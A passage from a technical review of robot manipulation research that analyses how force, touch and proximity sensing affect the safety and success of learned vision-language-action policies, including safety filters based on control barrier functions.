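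The impulse limits come from the average peak forces in the six trials that damaged the cup and the tea box. Some of those trials must have damaged the object at a force below the average, so a run that stays just under the limit may still damage a weaker object.

### How hard the robot pushes and grips

Plugging in a connector allows a more direct measurement, because force along one axis captures much of the risk. In *ContactDP*, Xing, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy to insert three plastic connectors with 4, 6 and 15 pins. The policy used a wrist camera, a wrist force/torque sensor and a gel touch sensor on the gripper. They compared it with a camera-only policy trained on the same demonstrations.

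Both policies ran on the same impedance controller, which was stiff sideways for precise alignment and soft in the direction of insertion. Any difference between them is therefore a gain beyond what a soft arm provides. The tests with CompliantVLA-adaptor could not isolate that gain.

A script produced the 100 demonstrations for each connector. It lowered the plug until the force rose above a threshold, slid it sideways toward the known position of the socket until the force dropped, and then pushed it in. The policy doesn't receive the socket's position, so it has to infer from its sensors which way to slide.

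Over about 50 runs per connector, the average success rate rose from 58.7% with the camera alone to 97.8% with all three sensors. The average peak force fell from 9.43 to 4.66 N. The results for each connector are less uniform:

| Connector | Inputs | Success | Peak force, all runs | Peak force, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-pin | Camera | 40.0% | 13.6 N | 3.7 N |
| | Camera and force | 89.0% | 6.3 N | 6.9 N |
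| | Camera, force and touch | 95.8% | 5.3 N | 5.0 N |
| 6-pin | Camera | 65.7% | 12.2 N | 12.1 N |
| | Camera and force | 87.4% | 4.4 N | 4.7 N |
| | Camera, force and touch | 97.7% | 5.2 N | 5.2 N |
| 15-pin | Camera | 70.4% | 2.5 N | 2.5 N |
| | Camera and force | 93.2% | 1.4 N | 1.4 N |
| | Camera, force and touch | 100% | 3.6 N | 3.6 N |

The wrist sensor accounts for the gentler insertion, cutting peak force by about half or more on every connector. Adding the gel sensor raised the success rate further, but it also raised the peak force on two of the three connectors. On the 15-pin connector, the policy with all three sensors pressed harder than the camera-only policy. Averaged over the three connectors, the policy with force but no touch was the gentlest, at about 4.0 N.

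The last column matters for judging safety. With the 4-pin connector, the camera-only policy pushed more gently in its successful runs than the other two policies did, and nearly all its hard pushing came in failed runs. With the 6-pin connector, it pushed hard even when it succeeded. Reporting force only for successful runs would therefore have hidden most of the benefit on the 4-pin connector but shown it on the 6-pin one.

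Policies can also output forces as well as receive them as input. In *Tabero*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA in simulation to adjust its grip to an adverb in the instruction. They replayed existing demonstrations with different gripper settings and labelled the weak grips "gently" or "softly" and the strong ones "firmly" or "tightly". The trained policy outputs a target grip force with each movement, and a controller adjusts the gripper until the fingertip force matches it.

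When told to be gentle, this policy gripped with 3.7 N on average, compared with 34.6 N for a camera-only version, but success fell from 87% to 52%. A version trained on grips at a quarter of full strength instead of a tenth averaged 8.5 N and succeeded in 79% of its gentle runs. Very light grips also failed often when the researchers replayed the demonstrations, so part of the problem is physical. A grip that is too light can also be dangerous if the robot drops a glass or a knife.

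The ninefold difference in grip force is not a clean measure of what touch contributes. The camera-only version had learned from demonstrations in which the gripper was only ever open or closed, so it had no way to request a soft grip. Wu and colleagues also varied touch input and force targets separately, which is more informative:

| Touch input to the policy | Policy outputs force targets | Success when told "gently" | Average grip |
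|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0 N |
| Yes | No | 1% | 2.0 N |
| No | Yes | 45% | 3.1 N |
| Yes | Yes | 52% | 3.7 N |

A policy with no touch input gripped just as gently once it had learned to output force targets, though the controller beneath it still used fingertip readings to reach them. Most of the gentleness therefore came from the policy's force targets and the controller's force measurements. Adding touch input to the policy raised the success rate by 7 percentage points. The zeros in the top row probably reflect a mismatch with the force controller, because the camera-only version with the open-or-closed gripper succeeded in most of its runs.

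Adverbs are also a fragile safety control. Given "lightly", a word that was not in its training data, the policy gripped with 14.5 N, about four times as hard as for "gently". It gripped with 18.1 N for "forcefully", which was also new, so it barely distinguished between the two new words.

### Crushed boxes, dropped boxes and falls

Too little force can be as harmful as too much. Murooka and colleagues tested this with a life-size humanoid that had to lift a box made of thin paper between its forearms. A run failed if the robot dropped the box or visibly crushed it. The person who judged the crushing did not know which policy was running, and the box positions were the same for every policy.

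With both camera and touch, the robot succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts. Without touch it succeeded in 6, and without the camera in 4. The policy without touch tended to leave a small gap between arm and box and then drop the box. The policy without the camera tended to crush the box even though it had touch readings, probably because it could not detect the box's width before closing the arms.

Fourteen attempts per policy are too few to settle whether touch helped. If touch made no difference, a gap at least as large as 10 against 6 would still occur about one time in four. The full policy also failed in all three attempts with the smallest box, while replaying a recorded demonstration worked in two out of three.

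The robot never fell in the real experiments, so the evidence on falls comes from simulation. The simulated humanoid had to tip a box onto its side, and the box could push back hard enough to unbalance it. Murooka and colleagues counted falls over 252 trials that included new box sizes and textures. The robot fell 10 times under the policy without touch, 3 times under the policy with touch and camera, and never under the policy with touch alone. If touch made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would still occur about 9% of the time. The touch-only policy's lack of falls is harder to dismiss as chance, but that policy also completed the standard task less often than the one with touch and camera.

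The label "without touch" is also slightly misleading. With every policy in these simulations, a lower-level controller moved the wrist away slightly when the skin there detected pressure, so the 10 falls happened on a robot that already yielded to touch at the wrist. When Murooka and colleagues switched this controller off, success dropped sharply for the policies with only a camera or only touch, and less for the policy with both. In this case, a reactive controller and a policy that uses touch complemented each other.

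Zhao and colleagues tested policies on two robot arms working together. The policy without touch sometimes pushed too hard while inserting an Allen wrench, and sometimes pressed a spatula too weakly against the pan to get under a toy fried egg. The two policies that received touch made neither error. This fits the pattern seen with the cabinet, but Zhao and colleagues identified the errors by watching the runs and give no force readings or counts.

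The masked policy in their comparison also lost a close-up view along with the touch images and the sound, because the camera inside the PolyTouch finger looks out through side windows as well as at the soft surface. The policy still had four other camera feeds. Imprecise grasps, such as holding a tool too near its edge, occurred 11 times with this policy and about 3 times with the others. Zhao and colleagues think the close-up view explains that difference, which would mean that at least some of the benefit came from better sight.

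### Contacts that the camera can't resolve

Touch made the clearest difference when a robot had to pick up salt. In a kitchen task from Xu and colleagues, a robot hand turned off a stove knob, moved a pan and took a pinch of salt from a container. The camera under the wrist was little help in picking up the salt. With touch, the robot completed every step through the salt in 75% of runs, compared with 15% without touch. Both policies completed the knob and pan steps in 95% of runs, so the whole difference arose at the salt step.

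On the same team's other tasks, touch made almost no difference. The robot picked up a small cube in 100% of runs with touch and 95% without. It opened an egg carton in 85% of runs with touch and 90% without. These figures come from policies that output finger movements relative to the current position. When the policies output absolute finger positions instead, adding touch often lowered the success rate.

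The other studies fit the same pattern. In the PolyTouch experiments, a blackberry and a blueberry looked alike to the cameras but felt different, and the policies with touch sorted them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the policy without. Touch raised success only from 50% to 54% when the task was splitting a toy egg over a pan, which was easier to follow by sight. Force and touch together added 56 percentage points on Xing and colleagues' 4-pin connector, which had the tightest fit, and 30 on the 15-pin one, which tolerated more error. The humanoid lifted the largest paper box every time, with or without touch.

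Touch therefore helps when the right next movement depends on a contact that the camera can't resolve. The contact may be hidden, as in the cabinet, or visible but too fine to judge, like the gap between the humanoid's forearm and the box. If the camera already shows what to do next, a touch reading adds little.

Policies that use touch can also keep working when an object's appearance changes. When Murooka and colleagues gave the simulated box a new checkered surface, the policies that used the camera failed, including the one that also had touch. The policy with touch alone was unaffected. The benefit was more limited with connectors. Xing and colleagues tested three connector types that they had left out of the training data. The policy with force and touch succeeded in 29 to 67% of runs, and the camera-only policy in 0 to 48%. Ten more demonstrations with one of these types raised the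 success rate from 36% to 90% and lowered the average peak force from 4.0 to 3.1 N.

How much a policy gains from touch also depends on the amount of training data. With all of its roughly 150 demonstrations of serving the toy egg, the PolyTouch policy succeeded every time, compared with 66% without touch. With two thirds of the demonstrations, the rates were 33% and 13%. With one third, neither policy succeeded. Large general-purpose robot datasets mostly lack force readings, so a team that adds a touch sensor usually has to collect new demonstrations with it, and the sensor has to last through the collection. Zhao and colleagues' finger lasted 35 hours of continuous rubbing against a spatula handle, while two commercial gels wore out after 1 and 3.3 hours.

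How far these results apply to safety depends on what each team measured. Brouwer and colleagues counted excessive force as a failure, Murooka and colleagues counted crushing as one, and Xing and colleagues and Wu and colleagues recorded the forces. Xu and colleagues measured only success. Their salt result shows that the robot needed touch to do the task, but failing to pick up salt doesn't necessarily cause harm. Each team tested its own method on its own robot, with no independent replication.

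None of the experiments put a person at risk. The cabinet policy's 26 N limit on net force is well below the 65 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a person's face, so a robot that always stayed within the limit would satisfy that part of the specification. But the policy learned to stay within it among boxes and cans, which mostly slide when pushed, and it still exceeded its limits in some test scenes. A trapped hand can't slide out of the way, and the demonstrations contained no example of releasing one.

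## Why a policy can receive force readings and still press too hard

A policy with a force sensor doesn't necessarily learn to use it. Lee (2026) showed this in *How Force Enters Matters* with a robot that lifts cases of battery cells off a stack with a suction cup. The cells tolerate at most 15 N, so the arm has to stop descending almost as soon as the cup touches the top case. The robot's only camera is on its head, and from there stacks that differ in height by a few millimetres look alike, so the policy needs the force readings to stop in time.

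A VLA trained for this task received the full wrench, along with a signal that the cup had formed a vacuum seal. In all three attempts on the real robot, it kept pressing until a separate safety layer aborted the run at 15.4 to 18.7 N. A second VLA learned from the same demonstrations and used the same force sensor, but the readings entered its network by another route. It stopped by itself in all nine attempts, with a median peak force of 2.5 N.

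### Two routes from the sensor to the movement

The first policy receives the six wrench readings in a list of 15 numbers. The other nine give the hand's position and orientation, the suction command and the seal signal. During training, the network has to learn which of these numbers matter and when.

For the second policy, Lee removed the wrench from the list and calculated a few simpler quantities from it, including these two:

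contact = (‖F‖ − F₀) / τ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

force magnitude = (‖F‖ − F₀) / τₘ, with no upper limit

Here ‖F‖ is the size of the measured force, F₀ is roughly its size at first contact, and τ and τₘ are scaling constants. The other two quantities are the vertical force and the seal signal. A small extra layer turns all four, written together as c, into a scale γ and a shift β. It applies them to the features h that represent the robot's state:

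h′ = (1 + γ(c)) h + β(c)

This technique is called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. Both γ and β start at zero, so attaching the layer to a finished policy changes nothing until training resumes. Since the force magnitude has no upper limit, its effect can keep growing at forces above those in the demonstrations. The second policy has slightly less information than the first, because it receives four numbers that summarize the wrench instead of the full wrench.

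### Changing only the force reading

Lee tested whether force caused the robot to stop, which a success rate can't show. Lee gave finished policies recorded moments from the descent, replaced the force reading with one measured during contact, and kept the images and everything else the same. A policy that uses force should then command less descent. A 100% reduction means the arm stops, and a larger reduction means it backs away.

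These tests also included two control policies. One received force readings by both routes. The other received them only by the new route, and Lee shuffled the readings among its training examples so that they no longer matched the movements. All four policies started from the same trained model.

| How force enters the policy | Descent cancelled at 8 N | Descent cancelled at 12 N | Deepest simulated press |
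|---|---|---|---|
| Full wrench in the list | 36% | 28% | 14.9 mm |
| FiLM layer only | 31% | 115% | 9.8 mm |
| Both routes | 42% | 30% | 11.9 mm |
| FiLM layer with shuffled values | about 0% | about 0% | 57.2 mm |

The first policy did respond to force, and at 8 N it braked slightly more than the FiLM policy. But its response weakened as the force rose, when it needed to brake harder. The policy with both routes behaved almost exactly like the first. It could already imitate the demonstrations through the old route, so training did not push it to use the new one.

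The simulated presses showed that the first policy had instead learned to stop mostly in response to the vacuum seal. In these runs, the seal never formed, as might happen with a misaligned cup or a press in the wrong place. The FiLM policy stopped in all six runs, but the first policy was still descending at the end of two. When the simulator did supply a seal, the first policy stopped within half a millimetre.

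The simulation was a mild test, because the first policy's deepest press produced only 13.1 N, which implies a stack several times softer than the real one. The real stack is stiff enough for the force to pass the limit between two observations, as calculated earlier. Lee concludes that no policy on this robot could succeed by braking at the moment of contact. A policy has to approach slowly, press deliberately and then retreat, as the demonstrations did.

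That makes the result on the real robot harder to interpret. The policy that made the nine picks was a separately trained version that responded only weakly to force, cancelling 3% of its descent at 8 N and 13% at 12 N. The strong braking in the table therefore can't explain why it pressed so lightly, and a cautious approach probably explains much of it. Two of the nine picks were less gentle, at 10.2 and 14.5 N.

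There are other reasons for caution. Lee treats 12 N as beyond the demonstrated forces, but the script that produced the demonstrations drew its target forces from 8 to 15 N. The FiLM policy also reset its force readings to zero before each run to correct for sensor drift of about 1 N a day, and the first policy did not. Both policies ran at only one common stack height, where one succeeded in all three runs and the other failed in all three. If the route made no difference, three successes and three failures would still divide this way one time in 20. The tests on recorded moments are stronger evidence that the route matters, because they changed one input and held everything else fixed.

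### Why imitation error could not tell the policies apart

Engineers usually check an imitation policy by comparing its movements with demonstrations kept out of training. By that measure, all four of Lee's policies were about equally good, with average errors of 0.84 to 0.96 millimetres per step. They included the policy with shuffled values, which had no usable force reading and never stopped in the simulated presses.

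One reason is that contact takes up very little of a demonstration. The six held-out demonstrations averaged about 195 recorded steps each (1,169 in total), and first contact lasts one or two steps. If a policy's movement is wrong by 5 millimetres on two of 195 steps, its average error rises by about 0.05 millimetres. That is less than the difference in average error between the best and worst of the four policies.

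The held-out demonstrations also contain no mistakes. They show the script pressing, stopping and retreating on time, so a policy that stops for the wrong reason still produces the right movement. The error would show up only if the seal failed while the force kept rising, and no demonstration includes that. More demonstrations of the same kind would not reveal the error. To expose it, someone has to change the force reading artificially or let the robot make the mistake.

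### Modality collapse and causal confusion

*Learning When to See and When to Feel* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes modality collapse as a policy relying too much on detailed visual input and ignoring sparse but critical force signals. Causal confusion, which Brouwer and colleagues suspected in their work with a cluttered cabinet, is broader because the misleading cue doesn't have to be visual. Lee's first policy, for example, relied on the vacuum seal.

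Both problems arise because imitation rewards a policy only for matching the demonstrated movement. Suppose a demonstrator always stops when the force rises, and the gripper always looks the same at that moment. A policy can then match the movement perfectly using the gripper's appearance, the force reading or both. The demonstrations can't show which cues the demonstrator relied on.

A policy tends to rely more on vision than on force. A camera supplies a full image at every step, and a VLA has usually learned to interpret images before it is trained to control a robot. A force reading stays near zero until contact, so most training examples don't teach the network to use it.

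Lei and colleagues compared several remedies on a Franka arm, which estimates external forces from the torques in its joints. The robot had to twist and lift the lid of an egg boiler, pull out a twist-lock connector, and put a water bottle on one of two plates depending on the bottle's weight. Every version used the same diffusion policy and differed only in how it combined torque and vision.

| Method | Bottle | Connector | Lid | All runs |
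|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 8/20 | 0/10 | 7/20 | 30% |
| Torque added as another input | 3/20 | 0/10 | 12/20 | 30% |
| Torque ignored outside contact | 14/20 | 5/10 | 15/20 | 68% |
| Full method | 16/20 | 7/10 | 18/20 | 82% |

Simply adding torque left the overall success rate unchanged, but success rose on the lid and fell on the bottle, so the policy wasn't ignoring the new input. When the arm moves freely, its torque readings contain noise and the effects of its own inertia, and these seem to have disrupted movements that had worked well with vision. Lei and colleagues saw the robot grasp inaccurately and stray from its path. A force input can therefore fail because the policy ignores it or responds to it at the wrong time.

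The most effective single change was a gate. If no joint's outside torque exceeded a threshold, the policy received a fixed placeholder instead of the torque features. The full method also uses two networks, one for vision and one for torque, and combines their estimates of the noise in an action chunk:

ε̂ = ε̂_vision + w (ε̂_torque − ε̂_vision)

The torque weight w is zero outside contact, and a small network sets it during contact. Lei and colleagues also tried letting a network set the weight both in and out of contact, though it still received the gated torque features. That network gave torque a weight of about 24% before contact and 23% during contact, so it had not learned to adjust the balance.

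The gate has a disadvantage for safety because the policy doesn't receive readings of touches too light to open it. This hardly matters for twisting a lid, but around people the threshold would have to balance missed contacts against false alarms, as it does in a collision detector.

Another remedy is to make vision less reliable during training. *EyeSight Hand* (2024) trained a robot hand to cut modelling clay with a knife, a task in which partial cuts were hard to tell from complete ones in the camera images. The policy succeeded in 50% of runs with vision alone and 70% with touch added. Also hiding the images during part of the training raised success to 90%. On a bottle-opening task, the policy failed every time with vision alone and with touch added, but succeeded in 30% of runs when the images were also hidden during part of the training.

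### When better training matters more than force

A robot may also fail during contact because it lacks precision. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) separates force failures, in which the policy doesn't respond to contact, from precision failures, in which it can't make small enough corrections. A plug pressed against the rim of a socket may look like a force failure when the policy just can't move the plug half a millimetre sideways.

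The team's method, FACT, addresses each problem separately. The underlying model, π0.5, generates movements by removing noise from an action chunk, much like the diffusion policies described earlier. Its usual training concentrates on very noisy chunks. FACT samples nearly clean chunks about six times as often, so the network trains more on small corrections. This change needs no force sensor or extra demonstrations.

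FACT also changes how force enters the model. The current reading adjusts the features in every layer of the part that generates movements, and that part also receives the force readings from the previous two seconds. Training doesn't update the force encoders when the force is below 0.5 N, so they don't learn from long stretches of meaningless readings.

The team tested five versions on a Franka arm with a wrist sensor, using 40 runs per task. Each version learned from the same 100 demonstrations per task, recorded with a control device that let the operator feel the contact forces. ForceVLA and TA-VLA are earlier designs that add force sensing to a VLA.

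| | Plug | USB | Button | Board erasing | Key | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no force | 30% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 15% | 39% |
| TA-VLA | 30% | 25% | 20% | 97.5% | 15% | 37.5% |
| ForceVLA | 32.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% | 40.5% |
| New training schedule, no force | 50% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 56% |
| FACT (new schedule and force) | 57.5% | 47.5% | 75% | 90% | 60% | 66% |

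The new schedule raised the average by 17 percentage points without force readings, and adding the readings raised it by another 10. Even on the button, which the robot had to press until a certain force locked it in place, most of the improvement came from the schedule. Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would have attributed all 27 points to the force readings.

Force readings helped most where vision gave the least information. In the key task, the keys looked identical but differed in length, so the robot had to feel when the key reached the end of the lock. Without FACT's force history, success fell from 60% to 20% on the key task and from 75% to 12.5% on the button task. On the two insertion tasks, the additional force input made no statistically significant difference.

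The board-erasing results fit the earlier evidence on soft controllers. An impedance controller running 1,000 times a second already kept the eraser against the board. The plain model succeeded in every run, so adding a force input could not raise its success rate.

Parés-Morlans and colleagues retrained each design with random noise in place of the force readings to check whether it used them. TA-VLA's performance did not drop significantly on any of the three tasks. ForceVLA's dropped significantly only on the key task, from 42.5% to 15%. FACT's fell from 60% to 5% on the key task and from 75% to 17.5% on the button task.

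The drop in FACT's performance when noise replaced its force input somewhat exaggerates the value of force. With noise, FACT did much worse than the version with the new schedule and no force input, which had reached 37.5% on the key and 57.5% on the button, so the noise itself must have caused part of the drop. FACT with real force readings beat that version by 22.5 points on the key and 17.5 on the button, which is a better estimate of what force added.

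The comparison with the earlier designs also depends on the base model. The Stanford team rebuilt both designs, which were made for the older π0, on π0.5. ForceVLA raised plug insertion success from 32.5% to 55% on π0, but that gain nearly disappeared on π0.5.

All these figures are task success rates. A run succeeded if the robot finished within 60 seconds, and the comparison doesn't include peak forces or force violations. In the key task, pushing past the end of the lock counted as a failure, so success there partly reflects appropriate force. The results show that policies can make better use of force readings, but not how many unsafe presses this prevents.

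### When touch lowers the success rate

Touch can also make a policy worse. In *End-to-End Dexterous Arm-Hand VLA Policies via Shared Autonomy*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm with a five-fingered hand, which had to pick up ten different objects and put them in a box, with ten attempts for each. A policy that used cameras and proprioception succeeded in 95% of attempts. When the team added fingertip readings, success fell to 82%. With 100 attempts per policy, a 13-point difference is unlikely to be chance.

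The same touch features had helped a policy that controlled only the hand. Cui and colleagues suspect the problem arises while the arm is reaching. If the fingers brush the table or each other on the way, the policy receives a touch signal unrelated to gripping. This resembles the effect of free-motion torque in Lei and colleagues' comparison, but Cui and colleagues didn't test the explanation. They suggest switching touch on only during the grasp.

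The demonstrations may also have left little for touch to add. A person steered the arm in virtual reality while an automatic policy that used touch closed the fingers. The camera-based policy therefore imitated finger movements that touch had already guided, at least partly, and it may have learned a suitable grip for these ten objects without touch readings of its own.

By contrast, touch helped in *RealDexUMI* (2026), which covers eight tasks for a robot hand with 20 attempts at each. Removing touch lowered the average success rate from 88.75% to 70%. As in the salt experiment by Xu and colleagues, touch mattered most when contact was hard to judge by sight, here in inserting a plug or picking up tea. The objects that Cui and colleagues' robot put in a box may have been so easy to grasp by sight that touch added too little to make up for any distraction it caused.

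The drop from 95% to 82% shows that adding a sensor can make a robot less reliable. It isn't evidence that touch made the hand more dangerous, because neither team's success rates measure how hard the fingers pressed.

### Using force only during training

If a policy has trouble using force while it works, engineers can use force to shape its behaviour during training. *PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated arm that touches four parts of a rubber ring with a thin probe. The policy's only inputs are two camera images and six joint angles. It learned first from 800 demonstrations and then through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements and adjusts itself to earn more reward.

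The reward at each step has several parts:

reward = new region touched + task completed − distance − jerkiness − tilt − time − excessive force

The simulator measures the force and applies a penalty when the force leaves the permitted range, which has an upper limit of 60 N. Another penalty keeps the policy's new movements close to those it learned from demonstrations. After training, the policy no longer needs a force sensor.

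Success rose from 60% to 100%, and the average run fell from 485 steps to 171. In a separate test of 50 runs per policy, Pang and colleagues compared the new policy's contact forces with those of the original policy, ACT, and two others that had learned only from demonstrations.

| | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 | PAC-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported median peak force | 105.4 N | 6.8 N | 8.4 N | 20.7 N |
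| Highest force | 8,452.5 N | 3,144.6 N | 7,349.0 N | 120.9 N |
| Readings above 60 N | 4.6% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Runs with any reading above 60 N | 20% | 56% | 88% | 6% |

The first row is difficult to interpret. If 56% of Diffusion Policy's runs exceeded 60 N, its median peak force per run must also be above 60 N, but the reported median is 6.8 N. ACT's reported median is 105.4 N, which is too high if only 20% of its runs exceeded 60 N. The fall from 105.4 to 20.7 N therefore can't describe the typical peak force of a run. The other rows are easier to interpret and also show a large improvement.

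Diffusion Policy and π0.5 each exceeded the force limit in more than half of their runs, and their highest forces were in the thousands of newtons. Both still look gentler than PAC-ACT when judged by the reported medians, because a median depends only on the middle of the distribution. It would stay the same if the hardest tenth of all contacts became a hundred times harder.

Those hardest contacts matter most for safety. If a part cracks at 100 N, one contact at that force damages it, however light the others are. A single hard contact can also break a finger. A robot that makes thousands of contacts a day will regularly produce even rare high forces. A useful safety report therefore needs the share of runs above the limit and the highest forces, as well as the median.

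The table also shows that ACT exceeded the limit in fewer runs than Diffusion Policy or π0.5, but for much longer. If each run had 300 readings, at ten a second, ACT spent an average of about 7 seconds over the limit in each run with a violation, compared with about 1 second for Diffusion Policy and almost 2 seconds for π0.5. A policy that could sense force would have had time to respond in many of these cases.

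The largest values can't be taken literally. A force of 8,452 N equals the weight of more than 800 kilograms, and a real arm would probably reach its motor limits or trip a protective stop well before that. Pang and colleagues attribute ACT's maximum to the probe being pushed into the rigid table. This is still a failure of the policy, even if the simulator exaggerates the force. But ten readings a second can miss short spikes, so the true peaks may sometimes have been higher than recorded.

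It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the force penalty. Reinforcement learning also gave the policy practice at recovering from its own errors, and the reward discouraged jerky movements. Pang and colleagues trained a version rewarded only for success, and it still completed the task every time, but they don't report its contact forces. Without those measurements, we can't rule out that better aim alone accounts for some of the gentler contact.

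PAC-ACT also can't detect an unexpected obstacle by touch. It learned movements that usually keep contact gentle when the ring is within 2 centimetres of its normal position. If someone replaced the rubber with something harder, the policy would have no force readings from which to detect the change. Even under the test conditions, 6% of its runs exceeded the force limit, and the highest force was twice the limit. No one has yet tested it on a real robot.

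### Inferring force from images

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FD-VLA*, trained a policy to estimate contact from its other inputs. During training, a module looks at the camera images and the robot's joint state and predicts the features that a real force sensor would produce. The training objective includes the size of its error:

loss = movement loss + λ ‖predicted force features − measured force features‖²

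The constant λ sets how much the force prediction counts. After training, the robot runs on the predicted features and no longer needs the sensor.

The team tested this on a real UR5e arm that inserted a plug, cleaned a whiteboard and pressed an emergency button, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate was 61.1% with predicted force, 38.9% with the real readings fed directly into the model, and 23.3% without any force information.

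The prediction works better than the measurement it imitates, even though the module can't create information that is absent from the images and joint state. This may be because the prediction leaves out much of the noise and slow drift in the raw readings. The module also combines vision and joint state before they reach the rest of the model. When Zhao and colleagues fed real force features into this module, success was 51.1%. More than half of the improvement over raw force therefore came from how the module combined the inputs, and the remaining 10 points came from replacing the real reading with a learned estimate.

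The three tasks also suit this approach. Pressing a button or wiping a board usually produces a predictable force, and the joint state can show when something is holding the arm back. A force estimate from the same inputs is less likely to help with a contact that looks normal and barely moves the joints, such as a finger trapped behind the plug. The results contain only success rates, so they don't show whether predicted force made the robot gentler.

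A policy that is trained with touch data but runs on cameras alone is also vulnerable to changes in camera conditions. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) tests such a policy, TacitTouch, on four simulated tasks. A change in camera conditions lowered its success rate by 19 percentage points on average. On tube insertion, the rate fell from 92% to 58%. A working fingertip sensor would still have registered the contact, although a policy trained with one might not have used that reading.

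Training with force readings can reduce the number of hard contacts without putting a sensor on every robot. But a robot working without a force sensor can stop in response to a collision only if it can detect the collision from its joints. In Lee's experiment, the policy that kept pressing exerted no more than 18.7 N because a separate layer was still reading the wrist sensor.

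## Avoiding collisions before contact

A touch sensor detects a collision only after it has begun. That can be enough when the robot is supposed to make contact and only has to limit the force, as with a plug or a drawer handle. But it is too late when the robot shouldn't make contact at all, as with a full wine glass or a person's face. *Exploring Proximity and Tactile Sensing for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls traditional tactile sensors "fundamentally reactive" for this reason.

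To avoid a collision, a robot needs an estimate of its distance to the object and a rule that limits its motion based on that distance. A slow arm needs little warning. At 250 millimetres per second, with a new command every 50 milliseconds, it travels 12.5 millimetres before it can respond and about 6 more while braking, so it could stop for a stationary object detected 2 centimetres away.

### How a safety filter changes a command

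A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. *VLSA* presents one called AEGIS, which works with an existing VLA without retraining it. At the start of a run, AEGIS locates the hazard in three steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector draws a box around that object in the image, and depth measurements turn the pixels in the box into points in space. The software then discards stray points, including the 20% farthest from the centre.
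3. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened sphere) that contains the remaining points.

A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper and moves with it. Its position comes from the joint angles, so the filter depends on proprioception as well as vision.

Ellipsoids make it easy to check for a collision, because two of them can't overlap if a flat plane fits between them. AEGIS keeps a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the distance h from that plane to the hazard's ellipsoid. As long as h is positive, the plane separates the two. This h is the control barrier function. At every step, the filter looks for the command u that is closest to the policy's command and satisfies a condition on h:

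minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h

The first expression measures how much the filter changes the command. dh/dt is how fast the gap grows or shrinks under u, and the engineer chooses the constant α, which is 10 per second in AEGIS.

The condition limits the gripper's approach speed in proportion to its distance from the hazard. The gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 10 centimetres away, but only 10 centimetres per second from 1 centimetre away. If the policy commands 30 centimetres per second straight toward a glass 2 centimetres away, the filter reduces the speed to 20 centimetres per second. It leaves commands that already satisfy the condition unchanged. The inequality implies h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt), so a gap that starts positive never reaches zero.

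### What AEGIS guarantees and how often it works

To test the filter, *VLSA* introduces SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds an obstacle to 16 LIBERO tasks, either close to the target object or in the robot's path. This gives 32 scenarios, each run 50 times, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9% when the policy π0.5 controlled both the position and rotation of the gripper. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because an obstacle that the robot knocks over can block or hide the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Steering around an obstacle can take the gripper to positions that the policy rarely encountered in training, and the policy may not be able to bring it back.

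AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, yet 31% of the runs had a collision. The proof assumes that the vision-language model names the right object, that the ellipsoids representing the gripper and the obstacle completely enclose them, and that the gripper starts at a safe distance. It covers only the gripper and the named obstacle, so the rest of the arm could still hit things. The model also sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector located it incorrectly. Discarding stray points sometimes removed part of the real obstacle, which made its ellipsoid too small. The collisions don't contradict the proof, but they show that a robot with ordinary cameras can rarely count on the proof's assumptions.

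### Guarding the arm and tracking the hazard

A filter that guards only the gripper may steer it around a glass while the forearm knocks the glass over. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended AEGIS with five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid, numbered k, has its own condition:

aₖ Gₖ u + bₖ żₖ + α hₖ ≥ 0

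Here hₖ is the gap between ellipsoid k and the hazard, and u is the commanded motion of the hand. Gₖ converts that motion into the motion of ellipsoid k, and aₖ is the effect of this motion on the gap. The vector zₖ is the direction the separating plane faces, żₖ is how fast the filter turns the plane, and bₖ is the effect of turning it. The first two terms add up to dhₖ/dt, so this is the AEGIS condition written out for each part of the arm. The same command u has to satisfy all five conditions.

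The filter also follows moving hazards. It fits an ellipsoid to the hazard once, then shifts the ellipsoid's centre four times a second using optical flow, which tracks small patches of pixels between images. The filter checks each command just before the robot executes it. These checks run 20 times a second and take about 2 milliseconds each on a laptop processor. The filter can therefore change a movement in the middle of an action chunk, while the policy is still working from an old observation.

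Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the filter in simulation under six conditions, with 624 runs each. In one, the hazard stood still, and in the others it moved at 50 millimetres per second in a circle, back and forth, or in one direction. As in SafeLIBERO, a run counted as a collision if something displaced the hazard by more than 1 millimetre.

| Average over six conditions | No filter | AEGIS | Multi-link filter |
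|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.62% | 35.74% | 27.27% |
| Robot touched the hazard | 53.85% | 23.61% | 13.17% |
| Task success | 62.93% | 62.55% | 61.38% |
| Safe success | 29.35% | 44.90% | 50.43% |

The averages include the stationary hazard, but for the five moving conditions alone, collisions fell from 62.1% to 28.5%. The reduction is larger if only direct contact counts, because the 1-millimetre criterion also includes cases where the robot pushes another object into the hazard. The multi-link filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its higher safe-success rate could be due to chance.

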